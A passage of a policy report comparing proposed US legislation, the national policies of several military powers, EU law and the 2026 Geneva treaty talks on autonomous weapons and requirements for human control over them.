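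If the Pentagon broke such a law, Congress would have to rely mostly on its own powers to hold hearings, subpoena records, delay nominations or cut a weapon's funding. It also uses smaller penalties. For example, the committee's draft NDAA, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would limit the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress gets a briefing on an unrelated laboratory project.

Courts would probably do little to enforce Gillibrand's bill or Kelly's, since neither creates a right to sue or a penalty. Victims abroad would face the same obstacle as the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles destroyed in 1998. The D.C. Circuit dismissed their case in 2010 because judges would have had to second-guess a military decision. A company that lost a contract might do better, since federal law lets bidders challenge a purchase that violates a statute.

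A president could also argue that Congress cannot tell the commander in chief how to fight. That argument is weaker against rules on what the military may build and buy, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to fund and regulate the armed forces.

### Bills that forbid a use

Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. The main one follows the directive in exempting supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed platforms. Unlike the directive, the bill has no exception for defending uncrewed vessels, so the Navy could not give an uncrewed ship an automatic gun to defend itself.

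For any other autonomous weapon, the Secretary would have to explain to Congress why a semi-autonomous one could not do the job. The weapon would then stay out of use unless Congress passed a joint resolution naming it and its mission. Special rules would limit Senate debate to ten hours, which prevents a filibuster, and the approval would expire after three years.

The bill has two practical problems. First, the Secretary's request must include a legal opinion that the weapon's intended use complies with the rules on distinction and proportionality. But the bill also forbids unapproved development, so lawyers might have to write that opinion before anyone had tested the weapon. Second, the bill lists semi-autonomous weapons among its exceptions and requires the Secretary to certify every excepted system. Read literally, the bill would require the Secretary to certify each new homing missile.

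Senator Slotkin's bill is a narrower prohibition. According to her office, it bans autonomous lethal weapons "without human involvement" and ensures that people set the limits within which AI may use lethal force. An officer who chooses a weapon's search area and type of target arguably already sets such limits.

The Coons–Reed bill would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment." This is already the Pentagon's standard, so the ban would mainly stop officials from abandoning it. To define the standard, the bill sorts weapons into two levels by how dangerous a failure would be, but these levels do not specify how much judgment a person must exercise.

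The bill would also allow a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the Secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notifies the defense committees, and no committee objects within 30 days. This committee veto may be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must generally act through both chambers and present the measure to the president. Gillibrand's joint resolution avoids this problem.

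### Bills that set conditions

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would keep the directive's two rounds of senior approval and make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks. However, it defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That could be a general who knows nothing about the particular strike. (The bill's nuclear clause revives the 2022 promise to keep people involved in "informing" the President's decision.)

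Schiff's most important condition would bar a weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting and attacking new targets after losing its link to its operators. The 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, and Schiff would extend it to autonomous ones. This would prevent attacks that nobody can stop, but it would also remove much of the military value of autonomy when an enemy is jamming communications.

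Kelly's bill would bar the military from fielding any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision until the Pentagon's testing director certifies it. An independent team would first try to jam and deceive the weapon, and engineers would have to retest it after significant software updates. The bill would also protect operators from reprisal if they report doubts about a weapon.

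A bipartisan House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, followed on July 16. It would subject intentionally lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop," according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or," oversight alone would be enough. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. Missile defense would be exempt. The check would help catch software errors, but it might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because the outdated database was itself a non-AI source.

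### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft NDAA on June 10 by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026). Section 1647 covers policy on autonomous weapons and AI, and section 1653 covers human oversight of the use of force. According to Arms Control Today, the Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The text would write the directive's review process into law, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

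Suppose an artillery unit launches a loitering munition to search 25 square kilometers for 40 minutes and attack any armored vehicle it finds. An officer has chosen the area, time and type of target, but nobody approves the particular vehicle. The table applies the committee's main clauses to this munition.

| Clause | What it requires | Effect on the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels" of it | The officer's decisions before launch could be enough |
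| Ultimate human responsibility | Design and use let commanders and operators exercise it over force | The unit must understand the weapon and be able to intervene |
| Supervision | Operators can supervise the weapon and receive adequate monitoring data | It needs a data link |
| Means to stop | Operators can intervene or end the attack, with a fail-safe for manual control | It needs an abort command and a safe response to jamming |
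| Records | The system keeps its target selection data and logic | It must transmit them before it explodes |
| Testing | It works as expected in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy | Testers must try it with decoys, jamming and civilian traffic |
| Incident repository | The Pentagon tracks failures, unintended behavior and near misses | An attack on a tractor would go on record |

"Ultimate human responsibility" comes from Kelly's bill, which defines it as the ability to exercise "informed human agency." A commander or operator must be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates, supervise or stop it when its design makes that appropriate, and ensure it complies with the law. This definition is more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment," but it does not require a person to approve each target.

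The munition would probably be lawful under the Senate text if it had a working data link and passed its reviews and tests. If jamming cut the link, nobody could control the munition manually, and the nearest substitute would be for it to break off its attack automatically.

A fire-and-forget version would be harder to justify. In Kelly's bill, the duties to allow supervision and intervention apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design." If those qualifiers applied, a manufacturer could leave out the data link and argue that supervision did not suit the design. Congress could prevent this by requiring every munition that searches for long periods to either accept an abort command or stop by itself after a fixed time.

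The other bills would treat the same munition differently.

| Bill | Could the unit use the munition? |
|---|---|
| Slotkin | Probably, if the officer's limits count as human involvement |
| Gillibrand | Only after Congress approved it by joint resolution |
| Schiff | Yes, after senior approval, but it could not pick new targets without a link |
| Kelly | Yes, although the testing director must certify it if it can attack unsupervised |
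| Coons–Reed | Yes, after review, with people monitoring it |
| House human authority bill | Perhaps not for five years, if the vehicles it picks count as AI-generated targets |

The last result may be accidental. A commander can check a target list against other intelligence, but has no time to do so when a munition selects a vehicle seconds before impact.

### The House version

The House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would direct the Pentagon to revise its own policy on autonomous weapons, while the Senate text would put requirements into law. President Trump has already ordered a revision, so the House clause might change little. The Secretary could also revise the policy again later, which has the advantage of letting the Pentagon correct a badly drafted rule without waiting for Congress.

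The two versions are closer on incidents. The House bill would create a program to identify, track and fix AI problems and vulnerabilities from development through operation, MeriTalk reported. The program would be broader than a record of weapon failures because it would also cover office software. The version that left committee in June also included a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

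### Objections

Arms control groups mostly think the Senate text is too permissive. Arms Control Today, the magazine of the Arms Control Association, notes that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, and that the text's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. The testing office would have to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. This is a serious weakness because most of the text's practical value depends on those tests. The Center for American Progress urged Congress in October to include "robust guardrails" in the final law.

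Neither the Pentagon nor the weapons industry seems to have publicly criticized these clauses in detail, but their general positions suggest what they would object to. Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfect AI, and companies that update software every few weeks would worry about repeated testing. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the House bill generally friendlier to industry and the Senate's approach sometimes more rigid.

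The concern about delay is reasonable for minor updates. The Coons–Reed bill partly addresses it by treating a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system as approved too. That would save time, but a variant that has similar specifications may still make new errors.

### Progress of the fiscal 2027 bill

On July 14, a Senate motion to end debate on whether to take up the bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. MeriTalk reported that Democrats voted against it and that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. The vote is therefore poor evidence of what senators think about autonomous weapons. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 219 to 206, largely along party lines. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists another Senate entry on July 27 about the motion to take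 up the bill.

The November elections made the outcome less certain. Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called total defense spending the most difficult dispute, closely followed by how Congress should respond to possible new military action against Iran. In early December, a headline on the page of Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* still described support for the NDAA as "tenuous."

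The Senate text is not part of the fiscal 2026 NDAA and is not law, contrary to some press coverage. That act, which became law in December 2025, contains different AI provisions. They include a steering committee on advanced AI, according to the legal research institute LawAI.

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so a late agreement is still possible, and negotiators could keep, change or drop the clauses on autonomous weapons. If Congress does not send the President a final bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, both versions and all six separate bills will lapse. The Senate bills' sponsors are all Democrats and would find votes more easily in the new Congress, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

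## Policies of other military powers

Britain, France, China, Russia, Israel, India and Ukraine regulate autonomous weapons through policy papers, ministers' promises and statements to the UN. None is known to have a statute on the subject. Britain and France reject "fully autonomous" weapons, but they define the term so narrowly that it excludes many weapons that choose their own targets. China proposes to ban a type of weapon that may not exist. None of the seven countries is known to have a published rule requiring a person to approve every attack.

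### Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets Britain's basic rule that weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement." This can mean supervising a weapon live or setting the limits within which it operates. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defenses may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles before anyone could react.

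In an annex to the policy, Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the UK government defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The promise is therefore partly circular, because the ministry decides case by case what involvement is appropriate. Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* criticizes the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" because it "could mean almost anything."

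The definition is still better than an earlier one, which described an autonomous system as able to understand "higher-level intent." According to Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, the earlier definition seemed to cover only weapons controlled by highly sophisticated future AI. The current definition is based on what people do, so it could in principle rule out a simple munition that nobody properly controls.

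In December 2023, a House of Lords committee asked the UK government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. A defense minister, the Earl of Minto, refused in April 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*, he argued that states that ignore the law could use a definition to constrain responsible ones, and he called a quick treaty "a gift to our adversaries." His argument against a definition is weak if the definition is purely national. The Pentagon has published its own since 2012, in a directive that still allows the weapons it defines.

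### The ministry's AI rules

In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence published more detailed rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936). Provisions that use the word "must" are compulsory for the ministry's staff. For every context in which the military will use a system, a project team must state where people are involved and who is accountable. It must also limit the system's behavior, for example by area or time. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until officials have reviewed it.

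JSP 936 does not list forbidden weapons. It explains that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. The ministry accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that a team could make a given concept acceptable.

The level of approval depends on a project's ethical risk:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
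| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defense, such as the investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The service or organization running the project |

The risk rating in Britain's JSP 936 measures the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. For example, a munition that searches for vehicles near a town might pose a severe danger to civilians. But if its developers assume that software will keep it out of the town, they could rate the remaining risk as moderate, and their own service could then approve the project. The Pentagon's directive is stricter on this point because it requires senior officials to review every non-exempt autonomous weapon. JSP 936 calls for "special attention" to AI that applies physical force, but referral to the ministry's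 central AI unit still depends on the level of risk.

Teams can also adapt requirements they cannot meet, as long as they assess and manage the extra risk. A cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state," which suggests the ministry did not expect immediate full compliance.

### What Britain is building

In May 2026, Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the human from the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same limits. According to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), he added that this was consistent with existing policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described British officials as considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets. Carns was more accurate, since the 2022 policy never contained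 that requirement. However, a weapon that chose its own targets would still violate the policy if nobody had set suitable limits on it.

The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) followed on June 30. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), a blog post by the aviation company MiGFlug, reports that the purchases include up to 24 armed drones to fly alongside the army's Apache helicopters. It also reports that some of the planned weapons will strike without a person authorizing each attack. If so, the plan uses a freedom that the ministry has had since 2022.

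Much of the other investment is in decision-support systems. In January 2026, the ministry named 26 companies that will develop software for Asgard, an army program to find and strike targets faster, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. A larger project would link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* argues that the project's success depends on organization and trust as well as technology. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence criticizes the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody can show whether faster targeting has made British strikes more or less accurate.

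The UK has kept the policy's wording after a change of prime minister. In a parliamentary answer reported in December 2026, defense minister Luke Pollard again promised context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact." 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

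- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement mainly concerns the companies that build the most advanced models and the danger that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. It does not mention weapons. G20 agreements are normally political commitments, so the compact would probably not be legally binding. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

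If governments applied the compact to weapons, its guardrail on human intervention would be stricter than Britain's policy. Under that policy, a munition that nobody can recall may have context-appropriate human involvement because an officer limited its search area, but nobody could intervene if it went wrong. Britain would then have to change its weapons policy or exempt military systems from the compact.

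### France's line between full and partial autonomy

In April 2019, France's armed forces minister, Florence Parly, promised that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond human control. In April 2021, the ministry's defense ethics committee made this promise more specific by defining a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules beyond the framework people set for it, and can decide to act without any assessment of the situation by military commanders. The committee recommended that France renounce such weapons.

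Under French policy, a partially autonomous lethal weapon may identify and attack targets on its own only after commanders have assessed the situation and set limits on the task, including its time and area. A loitering munition that searches a set area for armored vehicles is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but would be only partially autonomous under the French one. France would therefore permit it if a commander had properly assessed the area and the munition's software could not rewrite its own rules.

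France has promoted a similar division abroad. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) includes a 2022 paper by France and six other European countries. They proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

France's ethics committee is advisory, and a minister's promise does not bind later ministers. But France has so far been cautious in what it buys. The army calls its loitering munitions *munitions téléopérées*, or remotely operated munitions, because an operator directs the strike.

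### China's five features

China has proposed a treaty banning some autonomous weapons, which makes its position sound stronger than British or French policy. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It defines unacceptable weapons by five features. Lawfare traces this approach to a Chinese position paper from April 2018.

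The table applies the features to a radar-hunting munition like the Harpy. The last column shows how a designer could remove each feature.

| Feature | China's description | Does the munition have it? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes | A non-lethal payload |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably, once a crew has launched it | One human decision during the task |
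| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop it once it has started | Yes | An abort command |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only radars | Any working limit on targets |
| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, its functions are fixed | Software that stays the same after launch |

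The working paper proposes a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics," so the ban would not cover the munition. It would not cover some much worse weapons either. For example, a small drone that attacks anyone moving in a town and that nobody can call back would plainly be illegal under the law of war, but it would lack the fifth characteristic if its software did not learn.

The fourth feature makes China's proposed ban largely redundant, because the law of war already forbids weapons that kill regardless of their target as indiscriminate. The fifth is that the weapon develops abilities nobody expected. No army would knowingly buy such a weapon, since a commander would have little use for it. China compares its proposal to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, but that ban covered weapons that engineers had already built and armies could have used.

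The paper sets a strict standard for acceptable weapons, which must always be under human control and which people must be able to suspend "at any time." The radar-hunting munition does not meet this standard either, so it counts as neither acceptable nor unacceptable. China does not explain what states should do with such weapons, although it bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s and has since displayed a very similar munition, the ASN-301.

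China's paper describes the features as "not limited to" the five it lists and invites more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. But a weapon must have all the features to be banned, so adding a sixth required feature would narrow the ban further. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) finds that China kept the requirement for all five features through the 2025 talks, and that this requirement would allow many of the weapons China is developing. China also supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe," meaning after states agree on definitions and scope.

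The working paper is a negotiating position and does not bind the Chinese military. It lets each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons. In a later paper (2025), China says military AI should comply with the law of war and minimize collateral casualties, but does not repeat the five features. China has not published a domestic equivalent of the Pentagon's directive, so outsiders cannot tell what rules its engineers and commanders follow.

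### Russia and Ukraine

Russia rejects new international limits on autonomous weapons and considers existing law sufficient. In its papers for the Geneva talks, it accepts that people should retain control but argues that each state should choose how, and that direct control is not the only option. According to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control*, a Russian diplomat said in 2023 that other delegations might give priority to human control, but "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

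Russia's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon covers uncrewed systems that carry out missions without any operator involvement, but it excludes munitions, and loitering munitions are the autonomous weapons Russia is most likely to be using. The Lancet reportedly has advanced target-finding functions, although Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος notes that it is unclear how far people take part in the final decision. Because the Lancet destroys itself when it strikes, Russia could argue that it is a munition and so falls outside the definition, however it selects its target.

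In July 2026, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, according to Cole and Wilkinson. This was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement.

Ukraine is not known to have published a rule on autonomy in weapons, and its officials openly want more autonomy, mainly because of Russian jamming. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, called fully autonomous killer drones a logical and inevitable next step. Semafor reports that Ukraine's AI-guided drones can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming cuts off their operators. The Saker Scout drone uses computer vision to recognize and attack certain types of military target, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. As an example of the risks, the newspaper cites a May 2026 incident in which two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in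 Latvia by mistake.

Ukraine's experience will also influence British weapons. Under an agreement signed on August 24, 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. The data is valuable because it shows real vehicles under real camouflage. But software trained mostly on data from a front line that civilians have fled may perform worse in a city. JSP 936 addresses this problem by requiring teams to define a system's operating conditions and warning that AI cannot be expected to work reliably outside them.

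### Israel and India

Israel's diplomats have said that human judgment will remain part of any process involving autonomous weapons. Like the American standard, this wording allows a person to exercise judgment before launch. Israel has not published a detailed directive on how its forces apply the principle. The army's public statements mostly concern decision-support systems such as Lavender.

Israeli weapons differ widely in how much they leave to the operator. Harpy attacks radars by itself, while the related Harop sends video to an operator who controls the attack. Trophy, which protects tanks, automatically fires at incoming rockets because a crew could not react in time. Israel also exports such weapons, and buyers use them under their own rules.

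India has bought the Harop loitering munition and makes its own, the Nagastra-1, which an operator can call off and recover by parachute. In October 2024, the Indian military released a framework for evaluating whether AI is trustworthy, based on the principles of reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. These principles could help testers reject a bad targeting program, but they do not cover who must approve a strike. India's repeated promise that humans will make the decision applies to nuclear weapons.

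The Indian government regards a binding treaty on autonomous weapons as premature, but some Indian commentators want it to go further. *Rules about LAWS*, an October 2026 opinion article in Hindustan Times, urges India to help build international limits before militaries come to depend on these weapons.

### Domestic bans and European law

No state is known to have passed a law banning autonomous weapons as a class, although there is no complete public register of such laws, and a smaller country's ban could have gone unnoticed. The measures that campaigners sometimes cite as bans are weaker. In July 2018, Belgium's parliament adopted a resolution against the use of killer robots by Belgian forces, but the resolution did not make such use illegal. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons completely beyond human control, but a coalition agreement binds only the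 parties that sign it, and only politically.

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. According to the preamble, national security remains the responsibility of member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. The Act does apply if an army lends a surveillance program to the police for ordinary law enforcement.

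The EU has one binding restriction on autonomous weapons, in the 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund. The fund may not pay for the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage people. Projects on early warning and on defenses against such weapons remain eligible. The rule resembles the spending bans proposed in the US Congress. Member states can still use their own money to develop weapons that the fund cannot support, and the rule does not cover weapons that attack only vehicles or radars.

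### The policies compared

The table covers conventional weapons and shows only published rules, so secret orders may be stricter or looser.

| State | Is any autonomous weapon forbidden? | Must a person approve each attack? | Is there a legal review? | Can the executive change the policy alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | By policy, those without context-appropriate human involvement | No | Yes, a treaty duty with an established procedure | Yes |
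| France | By policy, fully autonomous lethal weapons | No | Yes, a treaty duty with an established procedure | Yes |
| China | Not at home, as far as is known; proposes a treaty ban on weapons with all five features | No | A treaty duty, but China discloses little | Yes |
| Russia | None known | No | A treaty duty, but Russia discloses little | Yes |
| Israel | None known | No published rule | By its own policy, since it has not joined the treaty | Yes |
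| India | None known | No published rule | No treaty duty, and no published procedure known | Yes |
| Ukraine | None known | No published rule | A treaty duty, but no published procedure known | Yes |

The review is the only one of these safeguards that a treaty requires, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A party to the protocol would still have to review new weapons if it dropped its policy on human involvement.

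Changes to a published policy are easier to notice and challenge. If Britain deleted "context-appropriate human involvement" from its policy, members of parliament could compare the two versions and question a minister. Other governments might not discover that China or Russia had loosened an unpublished order until they examined the wreckage of a weapon.

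## The Geneva talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. In September 2026, a group of experts agreed on the elements of a possible agreement. In November, the parties gave the group until 2028 to develop these elements into an international instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. The talks have not yet created any new legal duty.

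### How the convention makes rules

The CCW's rules on particular weapons are in five protocols. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A new protocol normally goes through four stages:

1. The parties give a group of governmental experts a mandate, either at a yearly meeting or at a review conference, which they hold about every five years.
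2. The group, which is open to every party, agrees on a report or a draft.
3. The parties adopt the protocol.
4. The protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and binds only the states that accept it.

The first three stages require consensus, meaning that no party formally objects. A state that dislikes a protocol could let the others adopt it and then stay out. If it blocks the protocol anyway, it probably fears that other governments would judge its weapons by the new standard, which might eventually become customary law.

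The parties set up the expert group in 2016 after three years of informal meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, which affirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and do not ban any weapon. Human Rights Watch reported that the United States, Russia, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference, where the parties agreed only to ten more days of talks. In 2023 the parties told the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature." This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The chair, Dutch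 ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then circulated a "rolling text" that he kept revising.

### The definition agreed in September 2026

The group officially adopted its report on September 4, 2026, but delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished in the early hours of September 5.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The September definition keeps this core. Before the group adopted it, the chair explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that it depends on what a system is capable of, not what its designers intended or what it mainly does. A ship's gun such as Phalanx would therefore seem to count even when its crew has set it to require a person's approval for each shot.

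A weapon also counts if people have set only the type of target. It does not count if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen the target or a "specific group of targets," which in the chair's example was a particular formation they had identified. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the United States could accept the definition without reclassifying much of its arsenal.

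Several delegations saw a loophole here. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from that week, Ireland's delegate argued that the longer a weapon operates, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes. Brazil wanted to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets," which would make clear that a person had chosen each target in the group. The chair's recorded explanation covers who must choose the group but not how recently, so it leaves open whether drones are still attacking a specific group if the tanks they were sent to destroy have scattered.

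Delegates also argued about the word "lethal." South Korea proposed limiting the definition to systems that use lethal force. Panama objected that the law of war also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. Under the compromise, a system with the necessary capability meets the definition even if a particular use only injures people or destroys objects.

### What the text would ban and regulate

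The chair told a September preparatory meeting that the elements include prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on accountability (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He called the agreement "a monumental result." Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but still a sufficient basis for negotiations, and reported that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The table compares the September result with the drafts of December 2025 and July 2026.

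| Subject | Earlier drafts | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | No use | Restrictions kept |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer of such weapons | States "shall refrain," with narrow exceptions | Removed |
| Design and development | Covered | References removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required in the July draft | References removed |
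| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Removed |
| Human role | Human judgment and control needed | Control and human judgment needed |

The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties (United Nations). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without that paragraph, the text would not stop a state from stockpiling a weapon it could never lawfully use, although a state that reviews its weapons should reject it before adoption.

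Removing "predictability" may matter less than it seems, because the July draft banned the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. To comply, a state would almost certainly need to know how its weapon behaves. Removing "traceability" and "explainability" is more serious, because investigators would need both after an unlawful strike.

The July draft already lacked the two provisions the ICRC most wanted: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, which earlier drafts had contained. The ICRC proposed wording for both in August but still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations.

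The report is not binding, and at least one state that joined the consensus interpreted it narrowly. Turkey stated that "must" in the text reflects only the obligations each state already has, and it denied that the text describes settled customary law.

### One weapon in each tier

Many governments favor a "two-tier" treaty, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The December draft has the fullest public wording of both tiers. Two hypothetical weapons illustrate how the tiers would work.

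The first weapon is a swarm of small drones that attack people in a town. The software learns from each strike and changes the criteria it uses to identify fighters. The draft prohibits using the swarm because nobody can predict whom the drones will attack on the second day, so their effects cannot be "anticipated and limited." The prohibition would apply even if an officer watched the swarm or approved the launch.

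The draft would allow the second weapon, a radar-hunting munition like the Harpy, under several conditions. A human must assess the legal obligations, and the state should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The munition must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly by itself. Someone should be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" it should destroy or disable itself. A munition that nobody can recall could therefore satisfy the draft if it destroyed itself after two hours over an empty coast.

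The same munition could move into the first tier if its user launched it for nine hours over a coast with several towns, because the tiers depend on weapons' effects "in the circumstances of their use." This makes the draft adaptable, but a manufacturer could not always tell from the design alone which tier applies.

The first tier adds little to existing law, which forbids indiscriminate weapons. The second could add more, since no treaty requires a state to limit an autonomous weapon's search time or number of attacks. But the draft uses "should" for these measures, so negotiators would need stronger wording to make them mandatory.

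### "Control and human judgment"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control," which combined the words that different governments prefer. By September, the chair and Turkey were both using "control and human judgment." In this order, "human" clearly applies only to judgment, so a government could argue that software may exercise part of the control as long as a person has judged the attack lawful.

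This reading suits the United States, which argues that the law of war already requires human judgment on distinction, proportionality and precautions, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Turkey stated that the wording does not create a new legal standard or require constant, direct control during every phase of use. Supporters of meaningful human control can still point to the word "control" and the accompanying measures. The phrase leaves the main disagreement between the two sides unresolved, which probably helped the group reach consensus.

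### The November review conference

The number of states ready to negotiate grew during 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties in August, and the number rose to 70 in September, a majority of the convention's members. By the end of the November conference, nearly 100 countries had spoken in favor of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, formally proposed starting negotiations (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026).

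Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week, and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates met informally to get around Russia's veto and reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR, is the source for this account and the main source for the positions below.

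| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Russia | Saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion |
| Peru | Had called for new binding law by 2021; its ambassador chaired the conference committee on autonomous weapons |
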